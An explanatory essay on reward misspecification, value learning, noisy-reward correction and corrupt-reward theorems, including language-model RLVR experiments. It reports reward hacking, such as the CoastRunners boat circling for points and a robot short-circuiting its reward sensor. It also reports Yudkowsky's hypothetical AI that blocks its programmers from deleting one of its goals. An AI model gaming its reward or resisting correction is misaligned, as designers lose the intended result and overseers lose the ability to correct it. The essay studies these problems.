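# Can an agent learn that its reward signal is a fallible measure of the true goal?

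## Reward as the goal and reward as evidence about the goal

Reinforcement learning trains software, called the agent, by scoring its behaviour instead of specifying the right behaviour in advance. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (such as the position on a game board), picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its complete rule for picking actions given what it has seen so far. It learns by changing this policy to increase its total reward over time. The reward may come from a person who watches and presses a button, or from a program that computes a score.

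Designers work this way because many goals are hard to describe exactly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house-cleaning robot. Cleanliness is hard to measure, so people teach the robot by evaluating its results. But an evaluation can be wrong if a scoring program has a bug, a sensor fails, or a supervisor misjudges the result. The true reward, which measures how well the agent achieves what its designers want, can therefore differ from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees only the observed reward.

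### The boat race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known case in which the reward did not match the goal. Most people take the goal of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score points by hitting targets along the route and get none for progress around the course. The researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming it would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

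The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It lost every race, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

The agent succeeded at reinforcement learning, since it found a policy that earned more of the reward it was trained on. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the problem to the reward itself. The targets worked as a shaping reward, which gives points along the way to make a task easier to learn but can also change which policy is best. Researchers also call such behaviour reward hacking, and language models now show it too. Krakovna and colleagues also ask whether designers could build agents that correct a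 mistaken assumption of this kind instead of exploiting it.

### Treating a score as testimony

An agent that corrected the assumption would have to treat its score as evidence, roughly as a careful doctor treats a test result. The standard method is Bayesian updating. The agent starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. It also needs a likelihood for each hypothesis, the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true. It multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the evidence.

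Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, explains Bayes' rule with a cancer test. One person in a hundred has the disease, and the test misses 2 percent of cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, 98 of the 100 sick and 990 of the 9,900 healthy test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 9 percent chance of having cancer, though most people guess 90 percent.

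He then applies the same rule to an AI's goals, in an early statement of the idea that instructions are evidence. "Friendly" is his word for behaviour that benefits people and does not harm them. Suppose the AI gives 90 percent probability to some behaviour X being Friendly. It expects the programmers to say "X is Friendly" 80 percent of the time if that is true, and 1 percent of the time, by mistake, if it is false. If they say it, the AI's probability that X is Friendly rises to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.001), or 99.86 percent. If they instead say that X is unFriendly, the AI becomes almost certain that it is, despite its prior.

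The result of that calculation depends almost entirely on the 1 percent. This figure is the AI's error model, its assumption about how feedback departs from the truth. If it were 80 percent, the programmers would be as likely to approve of a bad behaviour as of a good one, and their approval would leave the posterior at 90 percent. Yudkowsky admits that he made his numbers up, and he points out that they involve a circularity, since the AI's confidence in the programmers rests partly on what they have told it. He considers this tolerable because claims about their reliability are testable. His argument holds where the AI can check a claim independently, but it is much less comforting where the AI has only the programmers' word.

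Ten years later, Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, called such agents value learners. He objected that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human ones. A value learner can instead learn and maximise a utility function (a ranking of outcomes by how good they are) that it does not know at the start, but someone must first give it an idea of what counts as evidence about that function. The LessWrong forum's wiki entry *Value Learning* credits the proposal to Dewey, though the core idea already appears in Yudkowsky's programmer statements.

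### Two agents with the same beliefs

Everitt and colleagues made the contrast exact. Their agents do not know which world they are in. Each possible world μ specifies how actions change the state, what the true reward is in each state, and how the observed reward departs from it. The agent holds a probability b(μ) for each world and updates it as it goes. There are two natural ways to choose a policy π:

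- The reward maximiser picks the π with the highest Σ b(μ) × G_observed(μ, π), its expected total of observed reward.
- The goal-inferring agent picks the π with the highest Σ b(μ) × G_true(μ, π), its expected total of true reward.

A reward maximiser and a goal-inferring agent with the same prior will draw the same conclusions from the same experience, but they maximise different quantities. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Suppose both agents learn that this reading is probably false. The reward maximiser stands in the shower anyway, because it values a false reading as much as a true one, while the goal-inferring agent sees no reason to go there.

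In CoastRunners, a reward maximiser circles instead of racing because circling yields more points. It would still circle even if it knew for certain that the designers wanted a race.

The goal-inferring agent has to weigh at least two hypotheses: that the designers want points, and that they want a finished race and chose a poor scoring rule. Take the human players' score as what an ordinary race brings in, and let such a race be worth 1 whichever hypothesis is right. Circling is then worth about 1.2 if the designers want points and 0 if they want the race finished. An agent that gives probability p to the points hypothesis expects 1.2p from circling, so it should circle only if p is above roughly 0.83. A doubt of one in five would be enough to send it down the course. (Putting both hypotheses on a common scale is itself an assumption, and a different scale would move the threshold.)

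The agent cannot learn what p should be from its scores in the lagoon. Both hypotheses predict the same points for the same targets, so p stays at its prior value. An agent whose prior treats the score as true by definition has p = 1 and circles like the reward maximiser. OpenAI's suggested remedies all use information from outside the score. The agent could watch people play, most of whom try to finish, or receive a small amount of human feedback on whole episodes. It could also train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, since a typical racing game is about finishing. OpenAI added that this last inference can also fail, because an agent that has learned from racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might be just as lax in a setting where leaving the road matters a great deal.

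So the goal-inferring agent may succeed where the reward maximiser cannot, but it isn't guaranteed to. Everitt and colleagues say that using observed reward as evidence is not a fail-safe solution, and they support this with a formal model of corrupted reward in which both agents can do almost as badly as possible.

### A game with a fallible teacher

Suppose a learner is playing a board game like chess. It knows the rules and can calculate where a move leads, but nobody has told it that the true goal is to win. After each of its moves, a teacher presses a button to approve or disapprove, and these ratings are its observed reward.

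The teacher judges moves by the count of pieces. Its ratings are right in most positions, because capturing a piece usually helps to win. In sacrifice positions, however, the winning move gives up a piece while some other move captures one, and the teacher tends to approve the capture and disapprove the sacrifice. The teacher also occasionally enters the wrong rating by accident, but those errors are random and average out over many ratings. The misjudged sacrifices are a systematic error, so collecting more ratings from the same teacher would not remove it.

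A reward maximiser learns to capture in sacrifice positions, gets approval for it and loses games it was winning. A goal-inferring learner's behaviour depends on its error model. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for two goals, "win" and "take pieces", and assumes that the teacher presses the right button 90 percent of the time in every type of position. The teacher then approves a capture in a sacrifice position. That approval has probability 0.9 if the goal is to take pieces and 0.1 if the goal is to win, so the learner becomes 90 percent sure that the goal is to take pieces. Although it calculates correctly, a second such approval makes it almost 99 percent sure of the wrong goal.

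Suppose the same learner has a better error model, in which a teacher who wants it to win still approves captures in sacrifice positions 90 percent of the time. The approvals are then equally likely under both goals, so the learner's credence in each stays at 50 percent however many approvals it sees. It avoids the false conclusion but still doesn't learn which goal is the true one.

### Representing error, identifying the goal, acting on it

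These two failures have different causes, and a third can occur even when neither of them does. Distinguishing these failures clarifies much of the disagreement about whether agents can recognize that a reward is faulty.

An agent may be unable to represent the possibility that its reward is wrong. Most reinforcement learning methods allow for a noisy reward, as Everitt and colleagues note, but noise is the easier case because the observed reward can still be an unbiased estimate of the true one. The learner that trusted its teacher equally in all positions could represent slips of the finger but not a bias towards captures. Yudkowsky makes the point more generally, saying that an AI can treat its goal as correct by definition or as an approximation to something outside itself. The AI can count its present goal as mistaken only in the second case.

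A learner gains little from representing errors in its reward if the evidence cannot show where those errors are. A goal is identifiable if enough data would single it out. In the second calculation above, "win" is not identifiable from the teacher's ratings of sacrifice positions. More computing power would not help the learner there, because it needs either a different kind of evidence or an assumption that rules out some of the alternatives.

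Finally, the agent has to act on what it infers. A learner could be 95 percent sure that the teacher wants wins and still grab the piece, because approval drives its choice. It could also resist correction. Yudkowsky describes an AI that holds three goals as certain and whose programmers want to delete one. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue only two of these goals if the deletion goes ahead and all three if it blocks the change, so it blocks the change. A related problem is that an agent's existing values can affect its willingness to learn new ones, a difficulty that does not ordinarily arise in learning a fact. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) analyses this problem and offers an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

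Attaching probabilities to goals helps only if they are probabilities about something external. If particular signals simply raise and lower the numbers, Yudkowsky writes, "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." He warns that the supposed goals will then probably turn out to be proxies for those signals, and the agent would again be trying to get its reward button pressed.

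### Agents by design and agents by training

In every case so far, a designer has built inference into the agent by writing down the hypotheses, the prior and the rule for choosing, and the agent does the computation. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the exact computation is usually infeasible, and they treat their two agents as idealisations of practical algorithms. Tabular Q-learning, a simple method that stores estimated values in a table, converges in the limit to one of the two, the reward maximiser. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward from what a person does, is one attempt to build the other kind.

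The designers of a neural network that learns from rewards don't write hypotheses about the teacher into it. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely in similar situations, and any goals it ends up with are a by-product. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward will usually not be one of the main goals. If a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are mostly about rubbish and bins. The guarantee that learning ends in reward maximisation relies on conditions, such as trying every action, that no real agent could meet and survive.

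Turner also answers the objection that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that seek it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as reaching the bin, and that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing creatures that care mainly about fitness. This seems enough to refute the claim that training must produce reward-seekers, but it doesn't establish what training produces instead. Turner argues from the mechanism of training, considers only one family of methods (model-free policy gradients), and allows that trained agents may well value reward to some degree.

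The training rule also doesn't guarantee that a trained network will pursue the true goal. In the board game, approval for captures in ordinary positions could strengthen a tendency to win, to take pieces, or to make moves the teacher will approve, since all three lead to the same move in those positions. We also can't tell from the training rule whether the network will come to contain anything like a model of a teacher who misjudges sacrifices, or whether its moves will depend on that model. To find out, we would have to train the network and test it in positions involving sacrifices.

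## When the errors are random

Suppose the teacher in the board game does understand sacrifices, and her only fault is that she presses the wrong button 10 percent of the time. The learner shows her ten sacrifice positions, and she approves the winning move in seven and the capture in the other three.

If she wants wins, she slipped three times, and the probability of her ratings is 0.9⁷ × 0.1³. If she wants captures, she slipped seven times, and the probability is 0.1⁷ × 0.9³. Dividing the first by the second gives 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1 in favour of wins. A learner that started by giving the two goals equal probability is now more than 99.98 percent sure that the goal is to win, although three of the ten ratings favoured captures.

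Each approval multiplies the odds by nine in one direction or the other, so only the difference between the two counts matters (here, four). The learner doesn't need to know the exact slip rate. A teacher who slips 10 percent of the time would make three or more slips in ten only about 7 percent of the time, so the learner might reasonably suspect a higher rate. At 30 percent, the ratio falls to (0.7/0.3)⁴, about 30 to 1, which still favours wins. Any other rate below 50 percent also favours wins, and with enough positions the learner can become as sure as it likes.

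The calculation assumes that the slips are independent and that their rate stays below 50 percent in the positions that matter. A teacher who counts pieces breaks the second assumption, because she presses the wrong button most of the time in sacrifice positions.

### Correcting a yes/no reward

Most reinforcement learning agents have no list of goals to compare. They work with the average of the rewards they receive, so they need a correction that applies to the reward itself. Count approval as 1 and disapproval as 0. The miss rate, e1, is the probability that the teacher disapproves of a good move, and the false-alarm rate, e2, is the probability that she approves of a bad one. The corrected reward is then:

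(observed reward − e2) / (1 − e1 − e2)

With e1 = 0.2 and e2 = 0.1, the denominator is 0.7, so an approval counts as 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 and a disapproval as −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. A good move gets approval 80 percent of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. A bad move gets approval 10 percent of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. Each individual corrected reward is wrong, but the averages equal the true rewards, which makes the correction unbiased in the statistical sense.

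The formula works because good moves earn approval at the rate 1 − e1 and bad moves at the rate e2. Subtracting e2 gives bad moves an average score of zero, and dividing by the gap between the two rates gives good moves an average of one. The gap shrinks as e1 + e2 approaches 1. A teacher with e1 = 0.5 and e2 = 0.4 approves of 50 percent of good moves and 40 percent of bad ones. Each approval then counts as 6 and each disapproval as −4, so it takes a great many ratings for the average to settle near the right value. If e1 rises to 0.6, she approves of 40 percent of moves whether they are good or bad. Her ratings then carry no information about which moves are good, and the formula divides by zero.

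Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, brought this correction into reinforcement learning from earlier work on mislabelled training data. They proved that Q-learning with corrected rewards still converges to the best policy, with an upper bound on the number of samples needed that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − e1 − e2)². Compared with error-free rewards, this bound roughly doubles at error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, and is a hundred times as large at 0.5 and 0.4. They also trained agents on five Atari video games, estimating the error rates during training. Correction raised the average score by 84.6 percent when 10 percent of rewards were wrong and by 80.8 percent when 30 percent were. Everitt and colleagues' pessimistic results do not apply here, because Wang and colleagues assume that errors occur at random with fixed probabilities.

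An agent that skips the correction may only learn more slowly. With a yes/no reward, the average observed reward equals (1 − e1 − e2) × true reward + e2, where e1 is the chance that a true yes is recorded as a no and e2 is the chance of the reverse. If e1 + e2 is below 1, the errors shrink every difference between moves by the same factor and add the same constant, so the best move still has the highest average and even a reward maximiser will pick it. The constant does harm when the agent controls how long the game lasts, because the agent can prolong the game with pointless moves and, at e2 = 0.1, receive about one mistaken approval for every ten.

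*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out that once rewards have more than two levels, random errors can change which policy looks best. If a sensor reads a true score of 10 as 0 half the time, the average reading is 5, and a move that always scores 6 looks better. An agent that knows the error rates can still correct for the errors.

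### Error rates without an answer key

Using several independent raters can make it possible to estimate a teacher's error rate without knowing the right answers. For this idea, Wang and colleagues cite a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene on the error rates of observers.

Suppose raters A, B and C judge the same moves, and each is equally likely to err on good and bad ones. A and B agree on 74 percent of moves, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent. Define a rater's edge as 1 − 2 × error rate, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who flips a coin. Two independent raters agree with probability (1 + the product of their edges)/2, so the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives A's edge squared, 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. A's edge is therefore 0.8, and A's error rate is 10 percent. The same steps give error rates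 of 20 percent for B and 30 percent for C.

Dawid and Skene's method handles more raters, more possible answers and uneven errors. It starts from something like a majority vote, estimates each rater's accuracy against it, recomputes the likely answers giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. This is called expectation maximisation. The method needs raters who are right more often than not and who err independently, since raters who all undervalue sacrifices would agree with one another and look accurate.

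Wang and colleagues adapt the idea to a single source of reward. Their agent collects many ratings of the same move from a teacher, takes the most common one as the true reward, and counts how often the others differ. This works only if the true reward for a move is fixed, because otherwise the agent could not distinguish a wrong rating from a change in the true reward. The agent also cannot detect a mistake that the teacher makes every time, because the ratings would all agree.

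A single error rate also treats a near miss and a blunder alike, whereas people are more likely to approve of an action that is almost right. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, replace the fixed rate with a bell curve:

probability of approval = μ × exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the action and the trainer's preferred action, μ is the probability that the trainer approves of the preferred action, and σ measures how forgiving the trainer is. If μ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the trainer approves of the preferred action 90 percent of the time, an action one step away 55 percent of the time, and an action two steps away 12 percent of the time. A matching formula gives the probability of disapproval, which rises with distance. In the remaining cases the trainer gives no feedback. The algorithm alternates between estimating the preferred action and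 estimating σ, so it learns both what the trainer wants and how the trainer errs from the same feedback.

He and colleagues had 40 people train a virtual dog to catch rats, and 40 students teach a lamp which of ten brightness levels to use for reading, watching videos and talking. Their method needed 6.0 steps per situation to settle on a level the student was happy with. An earlier Bayesian method, which assumes that people approve only of the best action, with a fixed 10 percent error rate, needed 8.2. Students who set the lamp by hand needed 7.9, because they had to compare similar levels to find the one they liked.

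In simulations, the method also beat its rivals when the trainers' feedback did not follow a bell curve. He and colleagues required only that the best action have the highest chance of approval and the lowest chance of disapproval. They call this a mild restriction, which is probably true for lamps, but a teacher who misjudges sacrifices violates it.

### Language models with noisy checkers

Recent experiments have tested similar ideas on language models that learn to solve maths problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program scores each final answer 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then makes answers that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. The true goal is a correct answer, and the observed reward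 is the program's score.

These programs reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which more than 38 percent of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. The checker had often rejected them because the model wrote them in an unexpected form. The paper also cites evidence that language models serving as judges accepted 35 to 67 percent of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

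In their main experiment, Cai and colleagues flipped rewards at random, with a miss rate of 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. They trained four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on six maths benchmarks. Both the corrected reward given above and a variant that needs only the miss rate gave results close to those from error-free rewards. When the researchers deliberately supplied wrong error rates, the corrected reward performed worst with rates that were too high, because these shrink the denominator and magnify the noise.

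They then used a real rule-based checker and estimated its miss rate by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. With the correction, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 43.1 percent on the benchmarks, compared with 41.1 percent without it.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which removes any added constant and any change of scale. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this step would cancel their correction completely, so they apply the correction later in the calculation. Their corrected and uncorrected runs therefore differ in how they normalise rewards as well as in whether they use the error rates, and some of the gain may come from the normalisation.

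Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors in the answer key instead. They rechecked a published set of supposedly wrong answers with a stronger model and by hand, and found that at least 16 percent were right. After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, on keys with different shares of wrong answers. Compared with training on a clean key, accuracy fell by 1.5 percent when a tenth of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 percent when all of them were.

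When half the answer key was wrong, five modified algorithms, including Cai and colleagues' variant that uses only the miss rate, did no better than plain GRPO. All scored more than 3 percent below training on clean data on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems. Human errors also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a data set for turning questions into database queries and corrected the 62 percent that contained mistakes. Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected versions.

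The two sets of results differ partly because they involve different kinds of error. A checker that errs at random still rewards a correct answer most of the time, so repeated attempts at the same problem reveal which answer is right. If the answer key has a wrong entry, the checker rejects the correct answer to that problem every time. That error is systematic for the problem and can only average out across problems. Zhu and Kang object that the corrections assume independent errors at known rates, while real mistakes depend on the question.

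The corrections can still work when that assumption is modestly violated. Cai and colleagues tested them with a checker that missed 5 percent of correct answers in some formats and 45 percent in others, and always gave the same verdict on the same answer. The smallest Qwen model scored 20.3 percent with no training, 17.6 percent after uncorrected training, and between 31 and 32 percent with either of the two corrections. Estimating how often one answer replaces another in the answer key is harder. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* notes that this classical approach assumes a fixed list of possible labels, and a maths problem has no fixed list of wrong answers.

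The same 2026 paper adds that another standard remedy, training mainly on the examples a model already fits well, does not reliably help here either.

Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some answers in the key with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. With up to 30 percent of the key wrong, most combinations of model and subject performed about as well as they did with a correct key. Qwen models tolerated 70 percent in maths and science. Llama models got worse at 50 percent, as did Qwen models on graph problems. Llama fitted the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones, which suggests that it was memorising the key.

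### Higher scores from random rewards

In one run in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded each answer by coin flip, so the reward carried no information about whether the answer was correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 49.4 percent of the MATH-500 problems before training, gained 21.4 percentage points. It gained 24.1 points when they rewarded only answers that matched a wrong answer key, and 29.1 points with the correct key. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from coin flips or wrong keys, and some got worse.

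A coin flip is equally likely to come up heads whatever the designers want, so the likelihood ratio between any two goals is 1. An agent that inferred its goal from its rewards, and knew how those rewards were generated, would therefore end with the same beliefs about the goal that it started with. The extra 21.4 points must come from something else.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right about 61 percent of the time, far more often than its answers in plain language. Training on random rewards raised the share with code above 90 percent. Making every answer begin with a sentence about using Python raised the score to 64.4 percent without any training.

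Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update from pushing a word's probability too far from its previous value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20 percent either way. If a word has probability 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can then limit how far the word's probability falls but not how far it rises, so random updates raise it overall. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the dependable gain disappeared, and scores rose or fell by chance.

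Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised much of the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60 percent of a problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. It could not do this for any problem from a newer benchmark. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

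Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account and locates the shortcuts in particular layers of the network. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its authors believe Qwen had not seen, and argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. Neither explanation requires the reward to carry information about correct answers. Shao and colleagues warn in the 2026 revision of their abstract that large gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvement in ability.

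A rising score is weak evidence of inference even when most rewards are accurate. If nine rewards in ten are right, correct answers receive more reward on average, and GRPO will reinforce them even if the network doesn't represent the checker or its mistakes. Zhu and Kang removed that advantage with an all-wrong answer key built from the model's own wrong answers. The model received 149 percent more reward on this key than on clean data but ended up less accurate.

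## Why rewards alone cannot separate the goal from a systematic error

Suppose the teacher in the board game now approves the capture in all ten sacrifice positions. The learner considers two possibilities, that she wants wins or that she wants captures, and assumes she would press the wrong button 10 percent of the time in either case. If she wants wins, she slipped ten times in a row, which has probability 0.1¹⁰. If she wants captures, she never slipped, which has probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The ratio is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1 in favour of captures.

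But the teacher may instead want wins and count pieces, and approve the capture in a sacrifice position 90 percent of the time. Her ten ratings then have probability 0.9¹⁰, the same as under "wants captures", so they don't change the odds between the two hypotheses.

Here is the calculation for a learner that starts out almost certain that the teacher wants wins and only slips at random:

| Hypothesis about the teacher | Prior | Probability of the ten approvals | Posterior |
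|---|---|---|---|
| Wants wins, slips at random | 98% | 0.1¹⁰ | about 1 in 70 million |
| Wants wins, misjudges sacrifices | 1% | 0.9¹⁰ | 50% |
| Wants captures | 1% | 0.9¹⁰ | 50% |

The learner has found out that random slips don't explain the ratings, but its confidence that the goal is to win has fallen from 99 percent to 50 percent and stays there. The 50 percent comes entirely from the two small priors. If they had been 1.8 percent and 0.2 percent, the learner would have ended up 90 percent sure of "win" after the same ten ratings.

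Ratings of other positions would help only if the two remaining hypotheses predicted different ratings there. A teacher who wants captures and a teacher who wants wins but always judges by counting pieces approve the same moves in every position. If the second teacher counted pieces only in sacrifice positions, and elsewhere recognised a quiet move that wins, her ratings of quiet moves would distinguish her from the first.

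Even a slight disagreement is enough in principle, though detecting it can take many comparisons. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) considers two worlds whose true rewards differ only on a hard subset of cases, a share α of the total. On those cases the feedback departs from an even split by a small amount ε. The number of comparisons needed to tell the worlds apart scales with 1/(αε²). If α is 1 percent and ε is 0.05, this factor is 40,000, and if ε is 0.005 it is 4 million. As ε shrinks to zero the factor grows without limit, which is the situation in the board game.

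### A model of corrupt reward

Everitt and colleagues' formal model lets us ask how general this problem is. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning task, which consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability of reaching each next state from the current state and action. Their version, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, splits the reward into three parts:

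- The true reward R_true(s) is a number between 0 and 1 for each state s.
- The corruption function C_s takes the true reward in state s and returns what the agent sees there.
- The observed reward is the result, R_observed(s) = C_s(R_true(s)).

When the robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, C_shower returns 1 whatever the true reward is. In a state with an accurate sensor, C_s returns the true reward unchanged. The board game fits this model if a state includes the move just played. After a winning sacrifice, the true reward is 1 and the observed reward is 0. After the tempting capture, the true reward is 0 and the observed reward is 1.

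The corruption function is the same on every visit, so an agent that returns to a state gets the same reading and cannot average out the error. In models of random corruption, the reading can change between visits. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), for example, the learner receives an arbitrary reward with a small fixed probability at each step, and otherwise a noisy reading of the true reward. Most readings in every state therefore still reflect the true reward, however misleading the others are.

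The model also makes the agent's task easier than it might be in practice, because the agent always knows which state it is in and cannot change the corruption function. Everitt and colleagues list both as restrictions for later work to remove.

They measure performance by regret. In a world μ, the regret of a policy π over t steps is

Regret(μ, π) = max over π′ of G_true(μ, π′) − G_true(μ, π),

where G_true is the expected total of true reward. The agent doesn't know μ, only that it belongs to some class of possible worlds. The worst-case regret of a policy is its regret in whichever world of the class is worst for it.

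### The mirror-image argument

The first of the two negative results is a No Free Lunch theorem. If the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

Suppose the learner in the board game faces 100 sacrifice positions, and in each one the right move is worth 1 and the wrong move 0. In the first world, the goal is to win and the teacher's ratings of these moves are all backwards. In the second, the goal is to capture and the ratings are all correct. The learner sees the same ratings in both worlds, so it plays the same way in both. If it captures 70 times and sacrifices 30 times, its regret is 70 in the first world and 30 in the second. The two regrets add up to 100 for any mixture of moves, so one of them must be at least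 50. The worst possible regret is 100, and a learner that tosses a coin for each move has an expected regret of 50 in both worlds.

The general proof follows the same route:

1. Take any world with true reward R and corruption C. Its mirror world has the same states and transitions, the true reward R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s), and the corruption function C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). Both belong to the class, because the class contains all such functions.
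2. The observed reward in the mirror world is C⁻_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(R(s)), the same as in the original. No history of observations can distinguish the two worlds, and every policy behaves identically in both.
3. At each step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If a policy earns a total of G in the original over t steps, it earns t − G in the mirror world.
4. Let H be the highest total that any policy can earn in the original, and L the lowest. The policy that earns L in the original earns t − L in the mirror world, which is the highest total possible there.
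5. The policy's regret is therefore H − G in the original and (t − L) − (t − G) = G − L in the mirror world. These sum to H − L, so at least one of them is (H − L)/2 or more.
6. H − L is also the largest regret that any policy can have in the original world. Choosing the world where H − L is greatest gives the theorem.

More data doesn't help, because step 2 holds for histories of any length. A better policy doesn't help either, because steps 3 to 5 hold for all policies. A similar theorem applies to inferring what irrational people want from their behavior.

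Everitt and colleagues illustrate the result with the house robot. The robot may suspect that the high reward in the shower is false and bake cakes instead. But it cannot rule out that the reward for cakes is the false one and that its designers want it to be in the shower.

The theorem relies on some very strange hypotheses. A chess teacher who wants the learner to win and rates every move correctly gives the same ratings as one who wants the learner to lose and gets every rating wrong. The second teacher is implausible, but both hypotheses have equal standing in the proof. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since a class that allows every corruption function leaves effectively no connection between the observed reward and the true one. They treat it as a reason to state precisely what that connection is.

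### Two corrupt states are enough

One natural restriction is to assume that most readings are accurate. In Everitt and colleagues' second result (Theorem 16), some states may be safe, such as a laboratory where the designers have checked the sensors. The rest are risky, but at most q of them are corrupt. The environment is also easy, in that the agent can get from any state to any other, can stay in any state, and has many good states to find. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

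An agent that treats reward only as evidence might be expected to cope here, but the theorem rules out any such guarantee. For any q of 2 or more, there is a class of worlds that meets all these conditions and in which both the reward maximiser and the goal-inferring agent can suffer a long-run average regret of

1 − 1/(number of risky states).

With 100 risky states, this is 0.99 per step, when the most that any policy could lose is 1.

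The construction has ten rooms, and the agent can walk from any room straight into any other. Each room has a meter, and the readings are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The agent tours the rooms, works out which one has the highest expected true reward given the readings, and stays there for good. Suppose it chooses the room whose meter reads 1.0.

In another world, two of the ten meters are wrong. The room that reads 1.0 is really worth 0.1, and the room that reads 0.1 is really worth 1.0. Only two rooms are corrupt, and the true rewards still run from 0.1 to 1.0, so this world meets every condition. The readings are the same as they would be if all ten meters worked, so the agent makes the same choice. It earns 0.1 at every step when it could have earned 1.0, a regret of 0.9, or 1 − 1/10.

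A more suspicious agent does no better. Its prior may lead it to prefer the room that reads 0.7, but in one world in the class that room is worth 0.1 and the room that reads 0.1 is worth 1.0. If it distrusts the readings enough to settle in the room that reads 0.1, its regret is 0.9 in the world where every meter is accurate. Whichever reading the agent comes to prefer, that reading indicates a low-value room in some world in the class, and the agent cannot find out whether it is in that world.

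For the goal-inferring agent, the theorem assumes that the prior gives every world in the class a positive probability. It also assumes that in at least one world, once the agent has visited every state, a single state has a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others. Almost every prior meets this second condition, except some highly uniform priors under which the agent can remain indifferent between states after seeing all the readings. For the reward maximiser, the proof does not need this second condition, only a class in which a single state has an observed reward of 1.

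### How far the results reach

Both theorems concern the worst world in a class, and a sensible agent can do badly in a world that it rightly considers unlikely. Suppose the agent in the ten rooms gives 99 percent probability to all the meters being accurate and 1 percent to the swap. The room that reads 1.0 then has an expected true reward of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.991, well above that of any other room. If the agent's probabilities are right, staying there is the best decision. The theorem shows that using reward as evidence is not guaranteed to work, which is much weaker than showing that it usually fails.

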